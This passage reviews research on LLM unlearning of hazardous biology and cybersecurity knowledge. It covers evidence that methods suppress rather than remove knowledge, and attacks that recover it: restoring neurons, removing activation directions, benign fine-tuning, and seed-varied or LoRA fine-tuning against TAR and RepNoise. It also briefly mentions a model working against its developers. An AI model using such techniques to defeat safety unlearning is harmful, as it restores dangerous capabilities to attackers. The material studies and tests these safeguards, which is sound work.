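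In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. Shone and Dunlap concluded that most of the methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". Their conclusion covers only those methods, and Inc. Russia reports that the study does not prove that full removal is impossible.

### How the models hid their answers

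Earlier tests had mostly shown that knowledge came back. Shone and Dunlap also looked for what had been holding it down, by comparing individual neurons before and after unlearning. A neuron here is one unit of a multilayer perceptron, the type of component thought to store most facts. It responds to the text with a number, its activation, and adds that number times a fixed list of values to the residual stream. The residual stream is the running total that every layer reads and adds to on the way to an answer:

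contribution = a · w

Here a is the neuron's activation and w is its output vector, a fixed list of numbers. Because w does not depend on the text, the size and sign of the neuron's contribution to the total can change, but the contribution always lies along the same line.

The methods that scored best on the standard test behaved like a backdoor, a hidden response that a model gives only to a particular trigger, in this case text about cybersecurity. According to Infobae, certain neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on such text after unlearning but stayed weak on other text. Their contributions grew in proportion and overwhelmed those of the neurons computing the answer. Łucki and colleagues had described RMU similarly in 2024, as adding persistent noise once the model detects a hazardous context.

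In the other pattern, the model seems to compute the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it just before the output. Shone and Dunlap found this with gradient ascent, NPO, a variant called SimNPO, and TAR, a method designed to resist later fine-tuning. According to 凤凰网, unlearning raised the activation of the neurons responsible by a factor of 3 to 50, and by a factor of several hundred in TAR. These neurons had already been active on all kinds of text, so the damage spread to text unrelated to cybersecurity.

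Shone and Dunlap then returned a few dozen of each model's roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning. In several of the models, some of the suppressed correct answers ranked first again. Restoring randomly chosen neurons as a control had almost no effect, so the recovery came from the particular neurons the researchers had singled out, not from restoring just any part of the original model.

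Restoring a neuron copies weights from the original model, so the control does not rule out that those weights carried the missing facts back with them. But in their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. 凤凰网 reports that it took between 44 and 273 for 15 of the 18 facts tested. If single facts are spread that widely, a few dozen neurons could hardly contain the answers to many separate questions.

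Another experiment avoids the problem because it only removes something from the unlearned model. Two methods, K-FADE and CUT, had shifted the model's activations on cybersecurity questions in one consistent direction. When Shone and Dunlap removed that shift, the correct answer ranked first on 72% to 84% of questions, up from 32% to 47%. Two years earlier, Łucki and colleagues had used much the same approach to recover the biology score of a different model unlearned with RMU.

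The companion post also illustrates what deleting a fact precisely would require. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model pushes the output toward the word "John" in answers to questions about both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel. Switching off that neuron to remove the first fact would also weaken the second. When Shone and Dunlap disabled the neurons that linked *One Hundred Years of Solitude* to Gabriel García Márquez, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer.

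### When a recovered answer counts as knowledge

Saying that knowledge is "still there" can mean that a model favors the right option out of four, states the right answer without seeing any options, or explains it well enough for someone to use. Most of the scores above measure only the first ability. Łucki and colleagues found that, after a successful prefix attack, the RMU model could hold a conversation about the WMDP questions, but its replies were often wrong and overconfident. Infobae points out that Shone and Dunlap did not test whether any of the 14 models could help someone carry out an attack.

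Their figure of 14 also needs a baseline. A model never trained on cybersecurity material would probably rank the correct answer first more than 25% of the time, because question writers often phrase the right answer more carefully than the wrong ones. Looking only at questions that the original model got right would raise the rate further, since that selection favors questions with such clues. A majority is well above 25%, but its margin over the untrained model's score on the same questions is probably smaller.

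A small study posted on an online forum in 2026 examined what unlearned models wrote when their scores recovered. It used six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 73.2% on biology before unlearning. Removing a direction from the activations of the RMU version raised its score from 28% to 54%. The researcher then read the model's text for answers that had changed from wrong to right and judged only 40% of them genuine, meaning that the reasoning supported the chosen answer. The share was 47% for a related version of RMU. In the other cases, the reasoning contradicted the answer, or nothing in the text supported it.

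This seems to cut the recovery by more than half, but the researcher also read answers that had been correct both before and after the intervention, and judged only 63% and 60% of those genuine in the two models. The recovered answers should be compared with those rates rather than with 100%. The models contradicted themselves about as often when nothing had been recovered, so part of the incoherence came from damage done by unlearning and isn't evidence against recovery. The small samples suggest that multiple-choice scores overstate how much usable knowledge returns, but not that none does.

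The same study shows that recovery figures after benign fine-tuning need a matching measure of general ability. Training on arithmetic word problems, which contain no biology, raised the RMU version's WMDP score from 28% to nearly 70% while its MMLU score fell slightly, which is good evidence that it had retained the knowledge. Another version, which gradient-based unlearning had damaged so badly that it scored 25% on MMLU, rose from 26% to 54% on WMDP, but its MMLU score also rose, to 55%. The training had restored its ability to answer questions of any kind, which may account for the gain in biology.

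Even the damaged model is hard to reconcile with a claim of removal. Arithmetic problems could not have taught it biology, so any specialist knowledge it showed afterwards must have survived. The comparison instead casts doubt on the idea that the model had a specific block on hazardous knowledge, which the attack lifted.

### A method that withstood the attack

In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) argue that if unlearning often fails because it breaks something later training can repair, a method that breaks less might last longer. They explain Deeb and Roger's result by proposing that unlearning mostly damages general representations that harmful and harmless knowledge share. In their account, an attacker's texts use the same representations even when they cover different facts, so training on them repairs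 the damage and the "lost" facts return.

Sondej and Yang use the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" as an illustration. A model can become less likely to say "Paris" by losing the link to France, the meaning of "capital", or even the expectation that an answer follows "is". They compared the weight changes that different sentences produce. By their measure, unlearning the French capital also unlearned "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly.

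To test the argument, Sondej and Yang carried out 50 unlearning runs and subjected each to the same fine-tuning attack. They divided each run at the point where the model's loss on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts that text, had risen by 0.1%. The attack could usually restore accuracy lost after that point, but never accuracy lost before it. Sondej and Yang think Deeb and Roger found near-zero robustness because they had allowed the loss to rise by 5%.

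The pattern is striking, but Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, choosing the highest value for which the pattern held. Because they chose the cutoff to fit a particular set of runs, it needs testing on other models and attacks before it can serve as a general rule.

Their method, CIR, tries to keep each change specific to the fact. In ordinary training, the change to a layer's weights is roughly the product of two lists of numbers: the activations entering the layer and the gradients, which indicate how its output should change. Both lists consist mainly of features that appear in many texts. CIR finds those common features and subtracts them before calculating the change. For the activations, the calculation is

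a′ = a − (a · m) m

a_pure = a′ − Σᵢ (a′ · pᵢ) pᵢ

Here a is the list of activations and m is the direction of their average over many texts. The pᵢ are the principal components, the directions in which activations vary most from text to text, and the sum runs over the first 24 of them. The method treats the gradients the same way, with 36 components.

Suppose an activation has a strength of 10 along a direction common to all biology texts and 1 along a direction specific to one fact. An ordinary update would act mostly on the common part and harm the model's knowledge of biology in general. Subtracting the common part first leaves only the specific part for the update to act on.

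Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with 144 biology questions and 203 cybersecurity questions they selected from WMDP. Following Deeb and Roger's design, their attacker then trained the model for 100 passes over 80% of the facts, and they measured accuracy on the remaining 20%. They report that CIR lowered accuracy after the attack more than 30 times as much as the best earlier method they tried, did 30 times less damage to general performance, and took under 3 seconds of GPU time per fact.

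The factor of 30 is large partly because the earlier methods achieved so little, and dividing by a number close to zero gives a large ratio. None of those methods lowered accuracy by more than 1 percentage point under the same 0.1% limit, so Sondej and Yang raised their limit to 3% for the comparison. Still, the attack was the kind that had defeated earlier methods, and Sondej and Yang describe CIR's resistance to it on the biology questions as near ideal. This result is the best evidence among these studies that some unlearning does more than hide an answer.

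Sondej and Yang also found that the choice of training objective matters. An objective that directly lowered the score of the correct answer strongly prevented the model from recalling the answer unaided, but the model could still recognize it among four options. A tester who asked only open questions would have missed this. They took it as a sign that the approach might also fail to generalize in other ways, and used an objective that disrupts the model's internal representations instead.

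A method that resists fine-tuning may not resist other ways of recovering the knowledge. Zhang and colleagues' work suggests one reason for caution about CIR, since rounding a model's weights tends to erase small edits and CIR aims to disturb the model as little as possible. Low disruption does not necessarily mean small changes to each weight, however, so only a test on rounded weights would show whether CIR's edits survive.

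CIR's success also applies to a narrower task than the one Li and colleagues set themselves. Sondej and Yang wrote three sentences for each question and used them as the forget set, so the forget set contained every fact they later tested the model on. Li and colleagues wanted to remove a whole field of hazardous knowledge using a sample of texts. According to Infobae, Shone and Dunlap think a trained model might never fully forget cybersecurity knowledge that was missing from the forget set, and they propose separating such knowledge during training instead.

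## Arguments about what the word unlearning may promise

Several groups of researchers argue that even perfectly removing everything in the forget set would not give developers what they usually want from unlearning, which is control over what a model produces and what people can do with it. A better method would not refute these arguments, because they don't rest on the failures of particular methods.

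### Removing data and suppressing outputs

In December 2024, Bogen and colleagues, a group of more than 30 specialists in machine learning, law and policy, argued that "unlearning" had come to cover two goals, removal and suppression. Removal takes the effect of chosen training data out of a model, while suppression keeps chosen content out of its outputs. They judge removal by comparing it with retraining, so their idea of removal is close to equivalence. They later published the argument as a position paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025.

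In suppression, a developer changes the trained model or the software around it, for instance by adding a filter that blocks certain replies. Bogen and colleagues think suppression is arguably unrelated to unlearning and closer to alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developer intends.

Removing documents from a model's training data does not remove what the model can infer from the rest. Suppose a woman asks a company to delete her data, and the company retrains its model without it. The remaining training data still describes many people who resemble her. If a user gives the model her address and some demographic details, the model can combine these with patterns it learned from those people to reveal something about her health that she wanted to keep private. Bogen and colleagues add that even a wrong guess could violate her privacy.

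The argument rests on two premises that are hard to dispute: models generalize beyond their training examples, and users can add information of their own. So although removal may make an output less likely, it cannot guarantee that the output will never appear.

Bogen and colleagues also give a real example, CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses. Its training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but they include personal photographs in which the character appears. When asked for "Mickey Mouse", the model produces a recognizable likeness. Because the model had seen the character in those photographs, this is not strong evidence that it inferred the character's appearance from other material. The example better illustrates the difficulty of deciding what to delete. A developer who tried to remove Spiderman by deleting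 the official images could miss pictures of people in Halloween costumes. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colors red and blue might work, but it would also remove a great deal that nobody objected to.

Suppression has a different weakness. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognize Spiderman, so the system keeps the information even if the model loses it. That may not matter to a copyright holder who wants to stop infringing pictures from reaching users, but it matters to someone who objects that a company used her data without consent. For her, deletion might be enough, even if the model can still make inferences about her from data that other people agreed to share.

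Neither goal matches a whole area of law. US copyright law, for example, restricts outputs that are "substantially similar" in expression to a protected work, but it allows some of them, such as parodies. Courts decide such cases individually, and there is no formula a filter could apply. Deleting a work from the training data could also prevent lawful uses of it. Bogen and colleagues therefore want researchers to evaluate a technique against a specific legal requirement before claiming that it helps a developer comply.

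### Knowledge that returns through the prompt

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that even exact unlearning, the strongest form, cannot control what a model does with information that users supply. Through in-context learning, a model can use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. A user can therefore put the missing knowledge into the prompt, and the model can then behave as if it had never lost it. The researchers call this "ununlearning" and conclude that developers will still have to filter content.

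Suppose a developer trains a model without any text about a certain card game, and the model cannot identify which cards beat which. A user then pastes in the rulebook, describes a hand and asks for the best move, and the model works it out. The weights held no information about the game, so the developer has nothing left to remove except the general ability to follow rules.

One reply is that if the danger lies in the facts themselves, a user who can type them into a prompt does not need the model to state them. But Bogen and colleagues describe a user who has found a recipe for a toxic molecule and doesn't understand its finer points, which the model could explain. Another user might lack only one detail that is innocuous on its own.

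How much the prompt problem matters therefore depends on what a would-be attacker lacks. Removing facts from a model achieves little if the facts are public and the skill to use them is rare, but if the facts are hard to find, it withholds something the user can't supply. Shumailov and colleagues' conclusion holds in both cases because they claim only that unlearning is insufficient, not that it is useless. Tests such as WMDP do little to distinguish the two cases. Bogen and colleagues point out that WMDP's multiple-choice format leaves no room for open-ended reasoning about material in the prompt.

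### Harmful abilities from harmless knowledge

In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) begin with a demanding definition. They write that after unlearning, a system "should no longer exhibit or retain any knowledge or behaviors" shown in the forget set. Under this definition, the system must neither show the forgotten material nor still contain it. They go on to argue that unlearning cannot fully control dangerous abilities, especially in dual-use fields, where the same knowledge has both beneficial and harmful uses.

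Their argument depends on a distinction between knowledge and capabilities. A piece of knowledge, such as a single fact, is fairly localized. A capability comes from many pieces working together, each of which may be harmless. If a developer removes the texts that describe a security exploit, a model with basic programming knowledge may still be able to reconstruct the exploit. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove the programming knowledge too, which also supports legitimate work. Bogen and colleagues make the same point about school chemistry, which contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules but would be far too much to remove.

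Barez and colleagues argue that the difficulty of unlearning depends on how easily a developer can trace what is unwanted to particular training examples. They consider a user's personal records the easiest case and call privacy the most viable application of unlearning. General knowledge spread over many documents is harder to remove. Knowledge that is safe with one user and dangerous with another is harder still, and capabilities that no identifiable set of examples produced are the hardest.

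They also warn that removing knowledge could weaken a model's own safeguards. For example, a model that no longer understands security vulnerabilities might fail to recognize and avoid them. A developer may therefore need to keep some of the knowledge that seemed most important to remove.

Barez and colleagues base their argument on how capabilities arise, and they did not measure how often models rebuild what unlearning removed or how good the rebuilt version is. A weak model might have learned a whole school syllabus and still derive nothing dangerous from it. Rebuilding probably becomes more of a problem as models get better at reasoning, and it is a small problem for arbitrary facts such as a stranger's date of birth, which a model can't work out from other information as it can the area of a circle.

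### Three proposals for the vocabulary

If "unlearning" covers goals this different, researchers could name each goal separately. Three groups have proposed conflicting ways to do so.

In 2025, Ren and colleagues sorted unlearning methods into removal-intended and suppression-intended, according to their designers' aims. They suggested that data-protection law may require removal, while suppression may be enough for filtering out harmful knowledge.

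Ren and colleagues' own discussion of gradient ascent shows that a label based on intention does not describe the result. They describe an experiment with synthetic examples that the model was meant to forget, others it was meant to retain, and others it had never seen. At first, the model's internal representations of all three groups were similar. After unlearning, the retained and never-seen examples were still close together, but those it was meant to forget had moved far away. If the model had forgotten them, it should have treated them like the never-seen examples. Instead, it had apparently learned to recognize them and respond as if they were unfamiliar.

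Intentions can also be hard to establish. Ren and colleagues classify RMU as intended for suppression, although Li and colleagues had written that it "removes hazardous knowledge".

In 2026, Triantafillou and colleagues proposed distinguishing "untraining" from "unlearning" by how much the model should forget. In their account, training means fitting a finite set of examples, and learning means doing well on the wider population those examples came from. Untraining should therefore produce a model that matches one trained on the same data without the forget set. Unlearning should match a model trained without any of the examples in that data of the behavior the forget set represents, even though the developer may have only the forget set to work with.

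The difference between untraining and unlearning can be large in practice. Differential privacy limits how much a model can depend on any one training example, so untraining a single example from a model trained that way requires no change, but unlearning the behavior the example represents could require a major change. Triantafillou and colleagues also cite work on corrupted training data, in which methods designed for untraining failed badly when the researchers had found only some of the corrupted examples.

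The two goals also need different tests. Membership inference suits untraining, but a model could pass that test for every text in the forget set and still answer questions about the subject from what it learned in other texts.

In a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Yoon and colleagues propose reserving "machine unlearning" for equivalence to retraining a model with a precisely specified forget set left out. Triantafillou and colleagues instead call this "untraining", though they cite the paper and describe its motivation as similar to their own.

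| Case | Ren and colleagues | Triantafillou and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a user's data on request | may demand removal | untraining | machine unlearning |
| RMU, aimed at hazardous knowledge | suppression-intended | unlearning | obfuscation |
| Gradient ascent and NPO | removal-intended | an open question | output suppression |

Researchers also put the Harry Potter project in different categories. Triantafillou and colleagues list it under untraining, while Yoon and colleagues call it knowledge editing because the project trained the model to give replacement answers.

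### Yoon and colleagues' mathematics example

Yoon and colleagues want a strict definition because a forget set is a fact about the training data, whereas most other requests to forget depend on a policy. A developer told to make a model forget bomb-making cannot tell from the training data whether that covers only step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry as well, and so has to decide. Likewise, a request to forget Stephen King might mean his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations.

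To illustrate what their definition requires, they describe a company that trains a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model. The training makes the model better at mathematics in general. The company then has to make the model unlearn the data. It could train the model to refuse or fail the problems in that dataset, and the unlearning would appear successful in a test on those problems. But the model would still solve new problems with the skill it had gained from the unauthorized data.

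Suppose, for example, that the model solved 40% of new problems before the extra training and 60% after it. After the attempted unlearning, it solves none of the problems in the dataset but still solves 58% of the new ones. Many evaluations would treat the 58% as evidence that the method preserved the model's general ability. Under Yoon and colleagues' definition, it is evidence of failure if a model retrained without the data would solve only about 40%. If the company's other data would have taught the model the same skill, the model should keep it.

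This is a fairly easy case for their standard, because a company that added the material late in training might have an earlier version of the model to compare with. If a model absorbed hazardous knowledge throughout pretraining, there is no earlier version without it to use for comparison.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs*, the slides for their conference presentation, make four demands on authors:

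1. Reserve "unlearning" for results that are indistinguishable from retraining.
2. Call output control by its own name and don't claim deletion.
3. Compare the model with a retrained reference or a clearly stated substitute.
4. Look for remaining influence, using quantization, benign fine-tuning and paraphrased questions.

Under the third demand, refusing every question about the forget set can count against a model, because a model retrained without that data might get some of them partly right.

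Under this definition, a developer could perfectly unlearn a set of biology papers, and the model could still answer dangerous questions if other documents contained the same facts. Yoon and colleagues accept this, and say that a correctly unlearned model should be able to use whatever it learned from the remaining data. Their definition sets a high standard for removing the influence of data but does not guarantee anything about what the model will say. Adopting it would make research papers easier to compare, but a member of the public who heard that a model had "unlearned" the biology papers could still be misled about its safety.

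### Objections to the stricter vocabulary

One compromise is to keep "unlearning" as a general term and add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning". Yoon and colleagues call this reasonable, as long as each qualifier comes with a stated guarantee and matching evidence. Triantafillou and colleagues are less satisfied with the similar pair "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning". A developer can give a method a few documents and end up removing a whole concept, and it is unclear whether the qualifier should describe the documents supplied or the concept removed.

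A more practical objection is that suppression may be all a developer needs. Bogen and colleagues think it is often what interested parties really care about. They point to a 2019 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union on requests to remove personal information from Google's search results. The court required Google to hide the links from searchers in member states, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. Google's measures had to "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" people from reaching the links through a search on the person's name. This standard concerns access, and measures can meet it even if a determined searcher might still reach the links.

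Ren and colleagues likewise say that developers may prefer suppression if the model no longer reproduces the material in expected use, and Yoon and colleagues agree that controlling outputs is often sufficient. The objection is strongest for a model that users can reach only through a company's interface, where the company can add filters and watch for misuse. It is weaker if the company lets customers fine-tune the model, since even benign fine-tuning can undo suppression. It is weakest for open-weight models because, as Bogen and colleagues note, the weights alone cannot include a filter, so each developer who uses them has to add one.

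Requiring a retrained reference model is also hard to apply to whole concepts, because developers who drew the boundary of virology in different places would train different reference models. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that their definition doesn't cover abilities such as detecting edges in images, which may arise from so many kinds of example that there is no natural subset to leave out. Yoon and colleagues would reply that projects to remove such concepts or abilities therefore need a name other than unlearning.

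Claims of absence and of bounded resistance can be tested even when a concept has no single reference and equivalence is undefined. Choosing which virology questions a model should be unable to answer is a policy decision, but once someone has chosen them, experiments can test whether the weights still help a person recover the answers.

Fabien Roger, who devised the split-facts test with Deeb, argued in 2024 that removing information from the weights was still worth pursuing, although no method they had tried could remove much of what models learned in pretraining. He was concerned about jailbreaks and also about a model that worked against its developers. Such a model would be less able to do harm if it lacked certain kinds of knowledge, and developers could check for that knowledge fairly easily by fine-tuning the model.

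He thought removal was probably possible. One idea was to train a model on documents containing false versions of the facts, so that it could not tell which version was true. A simple form of this had failed in his and Deeb's experiments, and he acknowledged that false answers could mislead users. More encouragingly, after he and Deeb corrected an error in a dataset of randomly generated birthdays, their attack could no longer recover the birthdays from the unlearned model. However, they had taught the model those birthdays by fine-tuning, which limits what the result shows.

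Roger accepted part of the argument that Barez and colleagues would soon make. A capable model can rediscover some kinds of knowledge after they are removed, and he expected models to rediscover more kinds as they improved. He therefore did not think removal would restrain a radically superintelligent system. He argued for using it before such systems exist, on information that is hard to rediscover.

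One reader asked Roger whether the split-facts test was too strict. The reader suggested that even if someone could remove everything about Harry Potter from a model, the surrounding knowledge might still indicate what was missing, and a little fine-tuning might be enough to restore it. Roger doubted that developers could take much comfort from such a removal, because an attacker, or the model itself, might use the surrounding knowledge to work out the missing answers.

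## Robustness stated as a cost to the attacker

A developer who can't show that a model has lost its knowledge of a subject may still be able to show that recovering it would take an attacker a lot of effort. This claim is bounded resistance, the last of the four set out at the start, and researchers working on open-weight models relied on it increasingly from 2024. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares such claims with the rating of a household safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but a burglar with other tools or more time might still get in.

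### The claim and what counts as evidence for it

Let θ′ be the weights of the unlearned model and a an attack, which turns them into new weights a(θ′). The developer claims that

Acc(a(θ′)) ≤ s for every attack a in class A with cost(a) ≤ B

Acc is the attacked model's accuracy on the forgotten subject, s is the highest accuracy the developer will tolerate, and B is the attack budget. The developer has to name the class of attacks, A, because the claim covers only attacks in that class. If A contains only fine-tuning, the claim doesn't cover an attacker who edits the activations, however few resources they use. The developer also has to choose a unit for B, such as steps, tokens, operations or dollars.

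The true cost of recovery, C*, is the lowest cost of any attack in the class that pushes accuracy above s. The claim therefore amounts to C* > B, which is easier to refute than to prove. Suppose a tester sets s at 40% and gets a model to 60% in 200 steps. C* is then at most 200 steps, and no later discovery can raise that bound. Suppose instead that nine testers attack a different model for 1,000 steps each and all fail. They have not shown that its C* is above 1,000 steps, or even above 10, because an attack nobody tried might succeed within 10 steps.

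Failed attacks are some evidence that a safeguard is robust, and stronger evidence if the testers were skilled, knew how the safeguard worked, and had broken similar models with the same tools. But the lowest known cost of breaking a particular safeguard can only fall as people keep trying.

How large should B be? Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, assume that an attacker will not spend a significant fraction of the compute that pretraining took, since at that point "they could train their own model without safeguards". That is a ceiling, and a very high one. Someone who wants a single subject does not need to build a whole model. He could take a model that never learned the subject and teach it. The cost of doing so is the natural yardstick for unlearning:

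R = C*(unlearned model) / C*(never-taught model)

If the unlearned model needs 200 steps and the never-taught model needs 4,000, R is 0.05, and what remained in the weights saved the attacker 95% of the steps. An R close to 1 counts as removal in the practical sense defined earlier. R could exceed 1 if the developer had made the model unusually hard to teach.

Both costs are upper bounds, because testers know them only from attacks that worked, so the ratio R can be too high or too low. For example, R will look too low if a tester spends a month refining attacks on the unlearned model and an afternoon on the other model. A high R also provides no protection if attackers can download a comparable model that still has the knowledge for free.

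### Training a model against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and several colleagues had also worked on WMDP, whose unlearning method failed as soon as someone fine-tuned the model. They tried to fix this with TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). They call a safeguard tamper-resistant if it holds up "across a broad range of strong test-time adversarial attacks". This condition is weaker than the formula above, which covers every attack in the class, but experimenters can check it.

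TAR has two stages. The first scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text, much as RMU does. In the second stage, the software repeatedly plays the attacker. It fine-tunes a copy of the model for up to 64 steps, checks at several points how well the safeguard is holding, and then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would have gone worse. It does this 750 times, minimizing

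λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

E is the average over the simulated attacks, and L_TR is small when the model still performs poorly on the hazardous text after an attack. The retain loss and the weighting constants serve the same purposes as in RMU.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues first rewarded a high loss for the attacker, meaning bad predictions of the hazardous text, but the attacker's loss rose sharply for the first few steps and then quickly fell. They switched to rewarding high entropy, meaning that the attacked model spreads its probability almost evenly over all possible next tokens. In one 1,000-step attack on the finished model, the attacker's loss never fell below 7. The same attack restored a model protected by LLMU, an earlier unlearning method, in under 20 steps.

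The table gives the revised paper's results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent. The scores after attack are averages over 26 fine-tuning attacks for biology and 24 for each of the other subjects. Most of the attacks ran for 500 steps. The last column gives the model's score, before any attack, on the MMLU subjects it was supposed to keep.

| Subject | Safeguard | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack | Other subjects |
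|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | none | 70.5 | 70.5 | 67.3 |
| Biology | RMU | 31.2 | 64.9 | 65.8 |
| Biology | TAR | 28.1 | 35.2 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | none | 47.8 | 47.8 | 68.2 |
| Chemistry | RMU | 27.5 | 46.0 | 67.6 |
| Chemistry | TAR | 28.4 | 27.1 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | none | 46.4 | 46.4 | 68.2 |
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 29.5 | 42.2 | 66.8 |
| Cybersecurity | TAR | 23.6 | 28.6 | 60.7 |

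RMU and TAR have similar effects before the attacks, but afterwards RMU has lost most of its effect, while TAR has, on average, kept most of its own. TAR's second stage accounts for the difference, because the first stage alone left the biology score at 61.6% after attack. This robustness came with an average loss of 10.6 points on the other subjects.

When TAR kept the hazardous score low after an attack, the attacked model was also bad at everything else. Tamirisa and colleagues regard this as the attacker's problem, but they point out that an honest developer whose fine-tuning data happened to include some text on the forbidden subject would also end up with a poor model.

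One of their experiments suggests that the protection depends heavily on which attacks the training simulated. An early version did badly against attackers who fine-tuned it first on harmless text and then on hazardous text, with an average biology score of 58.7% after those attacks. When the developers added a short version of the attack to the simulations, the score fell to 29.7%. They present this as good news because it means developers can patch weaknesses, but it is also a reason to worry about attacks that nobody has thought to simulate.

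### How small changes to the test undid the result

Qi and colleagues examined TAR and a second safeguard, RepNoise, which pushes a model's activations on harmful questions toward random noise. They chose these two because the developers had stated clearly what the safeguards were meant to defend against, and they used only the types of attack that the developers had named.

Qi and colleagues ran three of the original fine-tuning attacks against TAR five times each, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the training texts. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the biology score to about 45%. Those figures fell within the range that Qi and colleagues saw, but the best of the five runs for each attack exceeded 60%, close to the model's score before unlearning.

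Other small changes had similar effects. A widely used fine-tuning program broke both safeguards more reliably than the developers' own code. TAR seemed to work partly by destabilizing the first few steps of an attack, so a routine adjustment to stabilize training gave attackers consistently good results. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone also largely restored the biology score. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to restore much of the model's ability to answer harmful questions.

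Tamirisa and colleagues reported a seemingly inconsistent result, though both may be correct. In their test, a TAR model fine-tuned on economics texts improved by 5 points in economics and only 2 on the hazardous biology questions. Their training setting was much gentler than the one Qi and colleagues used, and economics is further from the forgotten subject.

Qi and colleagues also objected to averaging results across attacks. Of the 28 attacks in the original TAR paper, 20 were variations on one method of fine-tuning on one dataset. Only two used LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Those two largely broke the safeguard, as Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves reported. The formal claim is about the best attack within the budget, so it should be judged by those two attacks rather than by an average in which they hardly count.

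The first released TAR model scored at chance on the biology questions in the usual format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the answers. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to hazardous text accidentally included in their retain data, and a retrained model no longer had the weakness. However, the retrained model often replied with gibberish to questions such as "What is microbiology?", and its score on grade-school arithmetic problems was 4.8%, down from 74.4% before TAR. Its MMLU score had dropped by only about 11 points, so most of the damage would have been missed by looking at MMLU alone.

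Tamirisa and colleagues accepted the finding about random seeds and explained how they had missed it. A bug in a software library had overridden the seeds they set, so their test attacks presented the data in orders already used in training. With the bug fixed, resistance to 1,000-step attacks varied from run to run, as Qi and colleagues had said. The model resisted nearly all of their 500-step attacks, and they based their revised results on attacks of that length.

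In its abstract, the 2024 preprint of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguard "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". The 2025 conference version changed "thousands" to "hundreds". Even the weaker claim has to be limited to certain kinds of attack, because the revised paper still describes the method's robustness to techniques like LoRA as varying. An appendix adds that tamper resistance raises the initial cost to attackers but "can eventually be circumvented".

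Qi and colleagues also advised researchers to be careful about describing methods as "forgetting" or "unlearning" information, since the information may still be in the model. They acknowledged that these safeguards may make some attacks more expensive. In the conference version of *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, they "caution against over-reliance on such methods in their current state".

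### Luck and repeated attempts

RepNoise had the same trouble with random seeds as TAR, and Rosati and colleagues, who developed it, had noticed. An appendix to *Representation Noising* (2024) reports that the safeguard survived three passes over the attacker's data with one seed but failed after one pass with another, at the same learning rate. They therefore left averages over seeds out of the main paper and acknowledged the sensitivity as a limitation.

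*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise with another safeguard, BECON, by how harmful a model's answers are after an attack. Over three seeds, RepNoise scored 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9, and BECON scored 27.5, 24.6 and 24.6. RepNoise is clearly safer on the first seed and clearly worse on the other two. An attacker who tried all three seeds and kept the most harmful result would get 44.4 against RepNoise and 27.5 against BECON. These tests cover harmful answers in general and have no forget set, but any measurement of relearning can mislead in the same way if it relies on one seed.

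A budget for one attempt is therefore not the same as a budget for an attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack works one time in five, a tester who runs it once will probably report that the safeguard held. An attacker who keeps trying needs five attempts on average, and has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The attacker has to recognize which attempt worked, but public question sets such as WMDP make that easy.

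### Tampering as a test, and distillation as a remedy

Che and colleagues (2025) treated tampering as a way to evaluate models, including models whose weights a company never intends to publish. A company can't test every prompt its users might try. But a tester who can change the weights or activations has more power than those users, so if the tester can't extract a piece of knowledge, the users probably can't either. Knowledge that the tester does extract after fine-tuning may still be out of reach for users who can only write prompts.

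Such a test can use very little fine-tuning. According to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the longest fine-tuning attack by Che and colleagues took 16 steps on at most 128 examples. *Deep Ignorance* also cites Che and colleagues as finding that circuit breaking, which scrambles the activations that harmful text produces, resisted tampering best, while TAR resisted it poorly and made the model less fluent. But circuit breaking quickly failed when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the protected models on ordinary Wikipedia text.

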